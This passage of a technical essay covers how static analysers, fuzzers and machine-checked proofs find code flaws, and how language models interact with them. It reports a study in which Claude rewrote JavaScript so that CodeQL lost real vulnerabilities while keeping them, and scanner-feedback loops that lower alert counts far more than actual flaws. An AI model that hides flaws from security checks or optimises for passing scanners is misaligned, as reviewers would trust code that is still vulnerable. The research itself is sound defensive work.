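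| Renaming | Bandit's query rule | Taint rule | Password rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alert on line 7 | Alert on the path from line 11 to line 7 | Alert on line 1 |
| `wanted` to `v1` | No change | No change | No change |
| `find_user` to `f1` | No change | No change | No change |
| `clean_id` to `f2` | No change | Extra, false alert on the path from line 17 | No change |
| `admin_password` to `v2` | No change | No change | Alert disappears |

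Renaming the local variable `wanted` changes nothing, because no rule refers to it and its binding stays the same. Renaming the parameter `safe_id` to `unchecked_id` would likewise not affect the three checks.

Renaming the project function `find_user` also changes nothing. The taint analyser follows the call on line 13 to the definition on line 6, and the two still match under the new name. Renaming could change the result if a rule looked for the function's original name, as Bandit's query rule looks for `execute`. If the team had written its own database wrapper with a method called `execute` and renamed it `run_query`, Bandit would still raise the alert, but with low confidence instead of medium. A team that reads only alerts of medium confidence or higher would no longer see it.

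If `clean_id` is renamed, the rule no longer recognises it as a sanitiser. Semgrep, which by default carries taint through `str(int(text))`, would then report the safe page as well. CodeQL, which drops taint at unmodelled calls, might report nothing on that path under either name. The effect of renaming can therefore depend on the tool's default settings as well as on the rule.

A missed vulnerability is more dangerous than a false alert, which at least draws attention to the broken rule. Suppose a programmer keeps the name `clean_id` but changes line 4 to `return text.strip()`, making the name misleading. The rule still treats the result as safe, so the analyser misses a real injection on `/member`.

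Renaming `admin_password` hides a real flaw, because the rule flagged the string as a likely password only by the variable's name. Unlike many access keys, `plover-4471` has no fixed format that a rule could recognise whatever the variable is called.

### An unchanged score of 0.1

*Impact of identifier normalization on vulnerability detection techniques* (Hinrichs, Diercks and Scandariato, 2025) compares static analysers with learned detectors on original and renamed code. The original code comes from BigVul, a collection of vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, and the renamed version replaces variable and function names with generic ones.

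| Checker | Type | Original names | General names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder, Cppcheck | Static analysers | F1 around 0.1 | Unaffected |
| LineVul | Specialised learned detector | F1 around 0.9 | Large drop |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | Language model | Much better than before fine-tuning | Consistent with original names |

Hinrichs and colleagues probably didn't rename library functions. Flawfinder recognises risky library functions by name, so if every `strcpy` had become `func3`, it would have lost many of its alerts. *Game Rewards Vulnerabilities* (2024), which tests learned detectors, replaces only the names of user-defined variables and functions. If Hinrichs and colleagues did the same, Flawfinder's unchanged score was predictable from its design.

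The result fits the argument about bindings, but an F1 of 0.1 is so low that its stability under renaming is weak evidence. If 5% of the functions in a collection are flawed, a program that flags every function has a precision of 0.05, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.1. Renaming would not change that program's score, because the program ignores the code.

A score this low also leaves little room for a visible fall. Suppose a scanner finds 100 of 1,000 flawed functions and raises 900 false alerts, which gives an F1 of 0.10. If renaming made it miss 30 of the 100, its F1 would fall only to 0.07. Both scores round to 0.1, although the scanner would have lost 30% of its correct findings. An overall score can also stay the same when the scanner gains as many correct alerts as it loses.

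Comparing the alerts one by one avoids this problem. The tester can scan a project, rename its own variables and functions with a refactoring tool, check that the tests still pass, and scan it again, listing every alert that appears in only one of the two scans. Each difference points either to a rule that uses names or to a fault in the analyser. The tester should include code on which the analyser raises many correct alerts, because the comparison can't show whether a rule depends on names if that rule raises no alerts in either scan.

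LineVul started from a much higher score and lost much of it, so its results depended heavily on names that don't affect what the code does. The fine-tuned Llama 3 depended on them less, so a learned detector doesn't have to rely on them so heavily. These results come from one dataset, and general names are a mild test because they don't suggest anything false about the code.

### Rewrites that keep the behaviour

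Renaming is one of many ways to rewrite code without changing what it does. Researchers use such rewrites to find faults in analysers, a method called metamorphic testing. If an analyser gives different alerts for the original and the rewritten code, at least one of the results is wrong.

In *Statfier*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2023) applied 12 kinds of rewrite to example programs for five Java analysers. They took the examples from the analysers' own test suites and documentation, so most rules had at least one program that triggered them. They found 79 faults. Developers confirmed more than half and had fixed 26 by the time the study appeared.

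One fault was in a rule of the analyser PMD against hard-coded encryption keys. PMD reported the key when the program declared the variable and gave it a value in one statement:

```java
String key = "Hardcoded Crypto Key";
```

It missed the same key when the program did this in two statements:

```java
String key;
key = "Hardcoded Crypto Key";
```

PMD's developers explained that the rule checked only the value given in the declaration, and they fixed the rule. The fault had nothing to do with the variable's name. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left renaming out of their test, partly because one of the five analysers checks coding style and may correctly flag a new name. Their 79 faults show that the form of the code can change a static analyser's results, but they are not evidence about the effect of names.

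#### Renaming in a test of 700 rules

*STAAGENT* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did include renaming. For each of 700 rules in five Java analysers, a language model used the rule's description to write a small program containing the flaw described and a test to trigger it. The model then rewrote the program in several ways, such as adding a branch that never runs or changing a local variable's name to a single letter. The researchers repeated the process with five models and checked the suspected faults by hand.

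The tests found 64 faults. In 43 of them, the analyser detected the original flaw but missed it in at least one rewritten version. In the other 21, it missed the flaw in both the original and a rewritten version, which indicates a gap in the rule rather than an inconsistency. Developers had fixed two faults and confirmed three more, and most of the other reports were still awaiting a response.

Each kind of rewrite exposed between 5 and 20 inconsistencies. Adding branches and loops exposed the most, and renaming was among the kinds that exposed the fewest. In one case, the analyser SpotBugs warned about a calculation that can overflow, but stopped warning when the model added a `switch` statement that had no effect on the result.

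Even so, renaming a local variable appears to have changed some verdicts, which shouldn't happen if the argument about bindings is right. A few rules may depend on variable names, or the models may have changed more than the name. Nnorom and colleagues report that two of the models, DeepSeek and CodeLlama, sometimes repaired the flaw while rewriting the program, and that many of DeepSeek's suspected faults were false for this reason. Their manual check should have removed such cases, but they don't explain the faults that renaming exposed. Some of the analysers also examine compiled Java code, where it's hard to see how a new name could matter, since compiled code identifies local variables by number and keeps their names, if at all, only as debugging information.

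To test names alone, a team should rename identifiers with an ordinary refactoring tool, not a language model. Any remaining difference in the analyser's results then has far fewer possible causes.

#### Analysers for Rust

Two systems from October 2026 apply metamorphic testing to Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, derived rewrites from Rust's official reference and found 46 faults in six analysers, 17 of which developers have confirmed. Missed vulnerabilities were a much bigger weakness than inconsistency. Each tool missed more than 90% of 320 known vulnerabilities, partly because the collection covers 84 flaw types and no tool covers more than 18.

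Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can't reveal a mistake that an analyser makes on both versions. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) therefore also had a language model repair a flaw or insert a new one to change the correct verdict. They found 66 faults in six analysers for Java and Rust, and developers confirmed or fixed 32 of them. In one example, the Rust analyser LockBud correctly reported that a program used memory after freeing it. LockBud raised the same alert after the model had repaired the program, although a separate tool that monitors the program as it runs no longer found the error. A renaming test would not have revealed this fault, because LockBud could have flagged the repaired code whatever names it used.

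#### CodeQL on 172 real flaws

Cao and colleagues tested whether CodeQL still finds a real flaw after someone rewrites the code around it. They collected 172 data flows that were behind published vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and that CodeQL reported in the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 then rewrote one function in each flow, with three independent attempts per flow. The researchers gave it CodeQL's alert and asked for a change that looked like routine maintenance, kept the flaw and made the alert disappear. Claude had no access to CodeQL's rules or library models.

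CodeQL lost 45 of the 172 flows (26.2%) in at least one of the three attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 13.6% of the time. It lost about 31% of the path traversal flows and 18% of the command injection flows. One researcher examined all 514 valid attempts, and a second rechecked every apparent success to make sure the flaw was still there.

In a control test, the same model received the same functions without the alert or any mention of a vulnerability, and was asked only to make them easier to read and maintain. CodeQL still reported the flaw after all 516 rewrites, though with only 172 flows, the true loss rate could be as high as about 2%. The 26.2% therefore applies to rewrites meant to remove the alert, and ordinary refactoring is much less likely to hide a flaw.

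The control test indirectly supports the argument about names. A language model that tidies up code will often rename a few variables, but the study didn't count renamings or test them separately. The causes of the losses are more informative. CodeQL almost always followed the data through ordinary code, even when a rewrite added variables. Every loss occurred at a library call whose behaviour CodeQL's models didn't fully describe. In 64 of the 70 rewrites that hid a flaw, CodeQL had a model of the library function involved, but that model was incomplete. The current release still has all of these gaps.

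Other analysers had similar gaps. Cao and colleagues ran ODGen, a taint analyser with a different design, on the rewrites whose original flaws it could detect, and it missed the flaw in 74% of them. A second taint analyser is therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of miss, at least for JavaScript.

### Written and learned dependence on names

If a static analyser's verdict depends on a name, it is because someone wrote that name, or a pattern that matches it, into a rule. A team can read the rule and predict which renamings will change the verdict, as in the table for the Flask application. An attacker can also read a published rule and choose names it doesn't match.

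A learned detector has no such list. Its dependence on names is spread over millions or billions of trained parameters, so a tester has to measure it on samples and can't be sure the results will hold for the next function. Detectors also differ widely. *Game Rewards Vulnerabilities* found that renaming did the most damage to detectors that used only the source code, while those that also received information about the code's structure lost less than 1% of their F1. One detector, DeepWukong, tended to call code safe after the renaming, which is more dangerous than tending to call it vulnerable.

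Renaming can also move a learned detector's scores across the cutoff between "safe" and "vulnerable". *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) reports that F1 at a fixed cutoff can change sharply when names change, even if the detector still ranks functions in a similar order. Choosing a new cutoff on code from the target project may restore much of the lost F1. When the detector was tested on a project it wasn't trained on, renaming slightly improved the ranking, perhaps because it removed names that were informative only in the training project.

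A language model's learned dependence on names helps when nobody has anticipated a particular name. A list of English patterns won't match `kennwort`, the German word for password, unless someone adds it. A language model will probably recognise the word, and may also notice that the program uses the string to log in. It therefore makes sense to have an LLM reviewer look for ordinary hard-coded passwords that the name patterns miss.

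A team can manage written dependence with two small checks. The first is a script that collects the names of the team's own functions from the analyser's rules and fails if any of them no longer exists in the code. It would have caught the renaming of `clean_id` before the false alert appeared. The second is a test for each function that a rule treats as a sanitiser. For `clean_id`, the test calls the function with `0 OR 1=1` and fails unless the function stops with an error, so it would catch the edit that kept the name but removed the protection.

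## Adding fuzzers and machine-checked proofs

A fuzzer runs a program on some of its possible inputs, while a machine-checked proof covers all of them. Misleading variable names don't affect either result, but both methods check only the properties that somebody chose.

### A parser that trusts a length

This C function parses a message made of the letter `N`, one byte that gives the length of a name, and the name itself:

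```c
1  size_t read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t size, uint8_t *name) {
2      if (size < 2 || msg[0] != 'N')
3          return 0;
4      size_t checked_length = msg[1];
5      memcpy(name, msg + 2, checked_length);
6      return checked_length;
7  }
```

The caller passes the message's true size as `size` and provides room for 255 bytes in `name`, the most that a one-byte length can ask for. Despite the variable's name, nothing has checked `checked_length`. If a message claims a 200-byte name but contains only `Ann`, line 5 copies those three bytes and the next 197 bytes of memory, whatever they hold. A program that then sends the name back may hand the sender somebody else's data. The repair is one line after line 4:

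```c
if (checked_length > size - 2) return 0;
```

A fuzzer produces bytes, so someone has to write a harness, a small function that passes those bytes to the code under test. This one has the form that libFuzzer, a common fuzzer for C and C++, expects:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    uint8_t name[255];
    read_name(data, size, name);
    return 0;
}
```

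A coverage-guided fuzzer then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a saved input and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, changing a byte or inserting a few more.
2. It runs the harness on the result and records which parts of the code ran.
3. If the run failed, it saves the input as a finding.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, it saves the input for further mutation. Otherwise it discards it.

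On `read_name`, the process might go like this:

| Input | Result | Fuzzer's action |
|---|---|---|
| `X`, 0 | Returns at line 3 | Saves the starting input |
| `N`, 0 | Reaches lines 4 to 6 for the first time | Saves it for mutation |
| `N`, 0, `q` | Runs the same lines again | Discards it |
| `N`, 9, `q` | Copies nine bytes, though only one is there | Reports a failure |

Coverage feedback can greatly reduce the number of guesses a fuzzer needs. Suppose a format begins with a four-letter marker and the parser checks one letter at a time. Blind guessing would take about 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts on average. With feedback, the fuzzer can keep each correct letter and move on to the next, which takes about a thousand guesses if it always changes the right byte. This advantage disappears if the parser compares all four letters in one step, so testers often give the fuzzer a dictionary of words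 that the format uses.

To report the last input in the table, the fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a way to tell that a run has failed. The simplest oracle is a crash, but copying a few bytes too many often doesn't cause one, because the neighbouring memory usually belongs to the same program. Testers therefore compile the program with a runtime memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which is unrelated to the sanitisers of taint analysis. The checker puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and stops the program when it accesses one.

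### What a crash proves, and what silence doesn't

Anyone can rerun the input `N`, 9, `q` and get the same error at line 5. An LLM reviewer might accept the name `checked_length` as evidence of a check, but renaming it to `v1` would not change the error, since the processor would perform the same copy.

Memory checkers are also good at exposing false bug reports from language models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic reported 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to Firefox's developers, and all of them were real. They credit tools like AddressSanitizer, which let them discard the model's invented flaws before reporting anything.

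A crash can still be a false alarm if the harness calls a function in a way that the real program never does. Even a fault that can occur in the real program may be of little use to an attacker.

A fuzzing run that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. If a million random inputs cause no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million such inputs would cause one. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker's inputs, because they aren't chosen at random.

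A flaw in the video tool FFmpeg survived for a long time in its decoder for the H.264 format. The decoder divides each frame into slices and records which slice each block of the picture belongs to, using 65,535 to mean "none". Real frames have only a few slices, but an attacker can build one with 65,536. The decoder then treats an empty position as part of slice 65,535 and writes outside its memory. Coverage feedback probably gives a fuzzer little help in finding this flaw, because the ten-thousandth slice runs the same code as the thousandth.

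In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, that had been exploitable since 2010. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, since an attacker can write only a few bytes. The several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which also found other flaws, cost about $10,000.

#### Flaws that don't crash

A fuzzer can catch the invoice page's missing ownership check only if the tester writes down the rule as a property:

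```python
def check_invoice(user, number):
    reply = get(f"/invoice/{number}", login=user)
    assert reply.status_code != 200 or owner(number) == user
```

Here `owner` looks up the account in the test data without using the application's permission check. The fuzzer chooses users and invoice numbers, and the assertion fails as soon as one customer receives another's invoice. Detecting leaked data also requires an explicit check, such as a test that puts a unique marker in one customer's record and fails if the marker appears in a reply to anyone else.

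Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find flaws that break a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest ones worked best.

### Ten years of OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz service has run fuzzers continuously on open-source software since 2016. By August 2023, it had helped to find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to the project's own description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. A later summary, *Proven Impact on OSS Security and Stability*, reports 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs. Nobody knows how many flaws the fuzzers missed, so recall can't be calculated from these totals.

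Some of the misses are in code that no harness reaches. Google had a language model write new harnesses, and SC Media reports that these extended coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by more than 370,000 lines. An ordinary fuzzer used the harnesses to find 26 flaws that Google said it could not have found otherwise, or about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines. One was an out-of-bounds write in the encryption library OpenSSL, which The Hacker News (2024) identifies as CVE-2024-9143.

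At the time, researchers at Google's Project Zero expected fuzzing to remain at least as effective as analysis by a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. A competition the following year gave better evidence of how the two compare.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws for about 143 hours without human help. Organisers had planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects. Together, the systems found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted, of which DARPA counted 18 and Zhang, Park and colleagues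 (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25.

All seven systems used fuzzers and language models, so the scores alone don't show what each contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran plain fuzzing, without any language model, on the same 63 flaws, for up to six hours per harness and three times over. Their counts give this breakdown:

| | Planted flaws | Plain fuzzing found | Only the teams' systems found | Neither found |
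|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

Fuzzing did badly on Java partly because the programs expected highly structured input, and partly because many of the flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. Its 75% on C overstates how well it works, since the organisers had planted easy flaws in some C projects to test repairs.

Zhang and colleagues credit language models with finding most of the teams' 22 additional flaws. Some of these flaws could be reached only through a pattern match, a compression step or a file format that random changes rarely satisfy. A model can work out from the code what input would get through, and the teams usually had it write a Python script to generate that input. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change to examine. A team that reviews pull requests also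 has a code change to examine, so a model that writes inputs for the changed code should be a useful addition to its fuzzer.

The teams also missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find, often because of how they had set up the tools:

- AddressSanitizer doesn't detect an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The video decoder dav1d had one, and finding it required a different checker, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. Several teams had included that checker, but only one handled the flaw correctly.
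- A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. Systems that tried each input once threw the evidence away.
- Five overflows in one function differed only by line number, and some systems merged them into one.

A team can catch such mistakes by planting a few flaws of its own and checking that its fuzzer reports them.

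The competition also shows that stopping a crash is weak evidence of a repair. Zhang and colleagues gave two repair agents, both using models from 2025, the crashing input for each flaw. Of the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, 20 of 53 from one agent (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other (46%) were wrong. Some limited how many times a loop could run without removing the cause of the endless loop. Others fixed one path to a flaw and left another open. The teams with accurate patches tended to test a patch on several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch, but 16% to 21% of their patches could still be wrong.

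### From many inputs to all of them

A fuzzer that tried a million inputs a second would need more than half a million years to try every 8-byte message. A proof can deal with all of them in a few lines. For the repaired `read_name`, suppose the claim is that the function never reads past the end of the message or writes past the end of `name`:

- Line 5 runs only if `checked_length` ≤ `size` − 2.
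- If it copies anything, the last byte it reads is `msg[checked_length + 1]`.
- Since `checked_length` + 1 ≤ `size` − 1, that byte is inside the message.
- One byte can't hold a number above 255, so the copy fits in `name`.

Without the repair, the first step is false and the proof fails.

A proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine closely. A machine-checked proof is thus the strongest deterministic check available, and a team doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it. Sound analysers such as Eva give a similar guarantee, but a proof can use arguments that a fixed analysis would never find, and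 so avoid many false alerts.

A proof guarantees only the claim it proves, which is called the specification. A version of `read_name` that always returned 0 would satisfy the memory claim but be useless. The proof also relies on a model of the machine or language, and assumes that everything the model leaves out behaves as expected.

#### A proved program that still crashed

An unusually direct test of these limits comes from code that language models wrote. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in the language Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that for any data under 1 gigabyte,

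decompress(compress(data)) = data

On its own, this theorem would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged. It covers only files that the library compressed, but an attacker would send a malformed file.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation and had a Claude agent attack the code with fuzzers and memory checkers. In nearly 106 million runs, these tools found no memory errors in the proved code. They found two flaws outside the proofs, both involving a length that the program uses without checking, as in `read_name`.

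A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents. The part of lean-zip that opens these files had no theorems, and it passed the recorded size straight to the code that reserves memory. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23, and the program then wrote past the end of them. Every Lean proof about a compiled program assumes that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the flaw.

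The lean-zip result shows that fuzzing is still worthwhile after a proof, because a fuzzer runs the whole program and can expose gaps in the proof, such as parts that were assumed to be correct. The Ethereum Foundation describes similar gaps, previously unknown, in the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces proofs that programs ran correctly. But lean-zip is one program, built by agents that had to prove their work, so it doesn't show how ordinary model-written code would fare under fuzzing.

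### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says such work used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most software.

The project turned existing fuzzing harnesses into specifications. A fuzzer would run the harness for `read_name` on many inputs and watch for a crash. The corresponding proof shows that the program exits normally on every input below a certain size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 harnesses, covering inputs under 64 MB.

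While searching for proofs, Claude also found and prepared repairs for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. A proof attempt can find such errors even if the input that triggers them is extremely rare, because the proof cannot proceed where the code doesn't justify the next step.

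These proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a figure of a billion. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the proof checker, the specifications and the model of the machine.

The guarantee applies only to particular entry points, so a function that no harness calls may still crash. It doesn't cover threads, libraries that a program loads while running, or faulty hardware. The proofs are for programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. Because they cover the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler, but a version compiled for another processor needs its own proof. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof of this kind for a program on x86, the design in most PCs and servers, and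 describes x86 as notably harder to model.

A proved library that gave one customer's invoice to another and then exited normally would also satisfy its specification.

Two smaller parts of the project checked for more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. The proof could not show that this description matched the real CPython, so fuzzing was a sensible additional check. The project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. The remaining differences, roughly 850, were all known edge cases.

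### When a model writes the harness or the specification

Language models increasingly decide what fuzzers and proof checkers look for. A model could write this harness for the flawed `read_name`:

```c
if (size >= 2 && data[1] <= size - 2)
    read_name(data, size, name);
```

Every message that passes this condition has an accurate length, so the fuzzer can never trigger the flaw. It will still run every line of `read_name`, and the coverage report will show the function as fully covered. The model may have added the condition simply because it took the name `checked_length` to mean that callers check the length first. Surface cues like this name can't affect the fuzzer directly, but they could still affect what it tests by influencing the model that writes the condition.

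The same condition is equally harmful in a specification. A precondition is what a proof may assume about the input. If a model adds the precondition that the length is accurate, the flawed function can be proved safe, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. *VERINA* (2025) gives an example of a precondition that was too narrow. A task allowed a number *k* to be as large as the count of distinct items in a list, but the model's precondition required it to be smaller. A proof based on that precondition would not cover valid inputs where *k* equals the count.

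A specification can also require too little of the result. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. In 1.9%, the proof referred to a property defined in a separate specification. That figure is less informative than the 94.7% because it misses some meaningful proofs, in programs that stated a useful property directly in the code.

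Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which accepts a program only if its proof refers to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. This can happen when the specification is too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 would pass, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

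Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Their company sells verification services, but the Dafny results support their argument.

A team can test a harness or specification by trying it on code it knows is wrong. For `read_name`, the team would remove the repair and run the fuzzer. With the first harness, AddressSanitizer should report the over-read within seconds. With the guarded harness, the fuzzer will find nothing however long it runs, which shows that the harness cannot catch the bug. A specification is too weak if a model can prove that the flawed version satisfies it.

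Somebody should also read the harness and the specification, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Preconditions need the most attention, because every caller has to satisfy them. `read_name` handles messages from untrusted senders, so no caller can guarantee that the length byte is correct.

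## Giving scanner findings back to the model that wrote the code

A development team can send a scanner's alerts straight back to the model that wrote the code, ask for a repair and scan again. This reliably reduces alerts, but it removes fewer flaws than the drop in alerts suggests, and some repairs break the program.

For `find_user`, the loop might run like this:

1. The model writes the function, joining the visitor's text onto the query.
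2. Bandit scans the file and reports a possible SQL injection on line 8.
3. A script sends the model its own code with the alert's message, flaw type and line number.
4. The model writes a new version, perhaps with a placeholder for the value.
5. Bandit scans the new version.
6. The script runs the project's tests.
7. If Bandit raises no alert and the tests pass, the loop ends. Otherwise the script sends back the remaining alerts and failed tests, up to a fixed number of rounds.

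### Which alerts to send back

Lunghi and colleagues tested a version of this loop called Steering, in which Semgrep runs after every line the model writes. When Semgrep raises an alert, a script deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue. The script does this at most five times per program. Only 11 of the 225 rules interrupted a model, and the table shows the six that did so most often. "Solved" means an insecure program became secure and still worked, and "broken" means a working program stopped working.

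| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 21 solved, 0 broken, of 33 | 2 solved, 23 broken, of 63 |
| Python's standard XML parser | 30 solved, 2 broken, of 99 | 9 solved, 6 broken, of 99 |
| `pickle`, which can run code hidden in stored data | 7 solved, 2 broken, of 12 | 3 solved, 6 broken, of 14 |
| Commands run through the system shell | 4 solved, 5 broken, of 45 | 1 solved, 3 broken, of 48 |
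| Requests to an address computed at run time | 2 solved, 5 broken, of 73 | Never triggered |
| A server open to outside connections | 0 solved, 18 broken, of 78 | 0 solved, 13 broken, of 82 |

Feedback from the XML rule worked for both models because the fix is to swap one parser for another. Removing `eval` usually means rewriting the code around it, which only the stronger model could do. A rule's official severity did not predict how well feedback from it worked, since the XML and shell rules share the highest level but had very different results.

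The last row covers the BaxBench alert on a setting that the tasks require. A developer would probably have dismissed that alert. The prompt told the models to ignore recommendations that conflicted with the task, but the three models in the study removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

A team should switch off rules that contradict a project's requirements before any alert reaches the model. Rules whose violations have a simple, local fix are good candidates for blocking a merge automatically. Other rules can block a merge too, but a person should handle their alerts unless the team has seen its model repair that kind of flaw without breaking anything.

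### What to send and how many rounds to allow

Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, gave eight models either CodeQL's message and line number or a longer explanation that GPT-4o had written from them. The message and line number alone helped every model. The explanation helped further on two of three benchmarks, mainly for models that follow instructions well. With feedback, the share of GPT-4o's programs that contained the targeted flaw fell from 25.6% to 9.9% on one benchmark. But the researchers also used CodeQL to score the programs, and they ran no functional tests.

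GitHub's repair tool, Copilot Autofix, sends the model more context. According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, the model receives the alert, the code around the source, the sink and the steps between them, roughly the first ten lines of each file involved, and the help text for the CodeQL query. For `find_user`, that would include line 12, where the visitor's text comes in.

Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds of revision. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five code models revised their own programs over three rounds. The share of secure programs rose by 6.00 percentage points in the first round, 1.66 in the second and 1.03 in the third, and later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) allowed ten rounds, but many programs had become hard to improve by the third or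 fourth. Three rounds is a reasonable limit, after which any remaining alerts should go to a person.

### Fewer alerts, but how many fewer flaws?

Blyth and colleagues had GPT-4o write Python programs for 470 tasks and then repair problems reported by Bandit and by Pylint, which checks code quality. When they sent back two issues per round, the share of programs with a Bandit alert fell from 45.05% to 13.41%, and the share that passed the functional tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%. They also sent back details of failed tests, so the scanners may have contributed little to the rise in the pass rate.

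More than half of the final programs still failed their tests. When both the old and the new version failed, the loop kept the one with the lower alert score, so for many programs it chose between versions using only the scanners' alerts.

Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, combined feedback from a compiler, CodeQL and KLEE, a tool that works out which inputs lead down each path through a program. CodeLlama-7B's rate of critical security defects fell from 58.55% to 22.19%. The model is small and old. It also received examples of earlier successful repairs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone.

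Lunghi and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured security separately from the scanner. These are the results of Steering on RiskyPy, the set of tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions:

| | Works, no alerts | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, no feedback | 10.0% | 96.3% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering | 57.1% | 82.2% | 64.4% |
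| Qwen2.5-72B, no feedback | 19.2% | 82.6% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Steering | 44.3% | 62.6% | 30.6% |

DeepSeek gained 47 points in the first column but only 12 in the last, while Qwen gained 25 in the first and lost 4 in the last. The researchers compared four scanner-guided methods on three models. The number of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the number of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only 2.

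A language model judged security here, and two human experts agreed on only 66% of a sample of 50 programs, so the figures in the last column are approximate. DeepSeek also reached 63.5% when it criticised and revised its own code without a scanner. Much of the gain may therefore come from having the model re-examine its code, although self-critique used 18.3 times as many output tokens as a single attempt, compared with 1.7 times for Steering.

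*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) makes a similar comparison with newer models. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the number of findings. On four models, the share of programs with a security alert fell by 29 to 32 points, but the share of working applications that withstood BaxBench's exploits rose by only 3 to 6 points. Generating four solutions and choosing among them with the same tests and scanners did better than the loop on BaxBench for three of the four models, though most of the differences were small. The loop also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on HumanEval+, a test of ordinary coding, from 96.40% to 90.23%. The model showed no such loss on contest problems published after its training.

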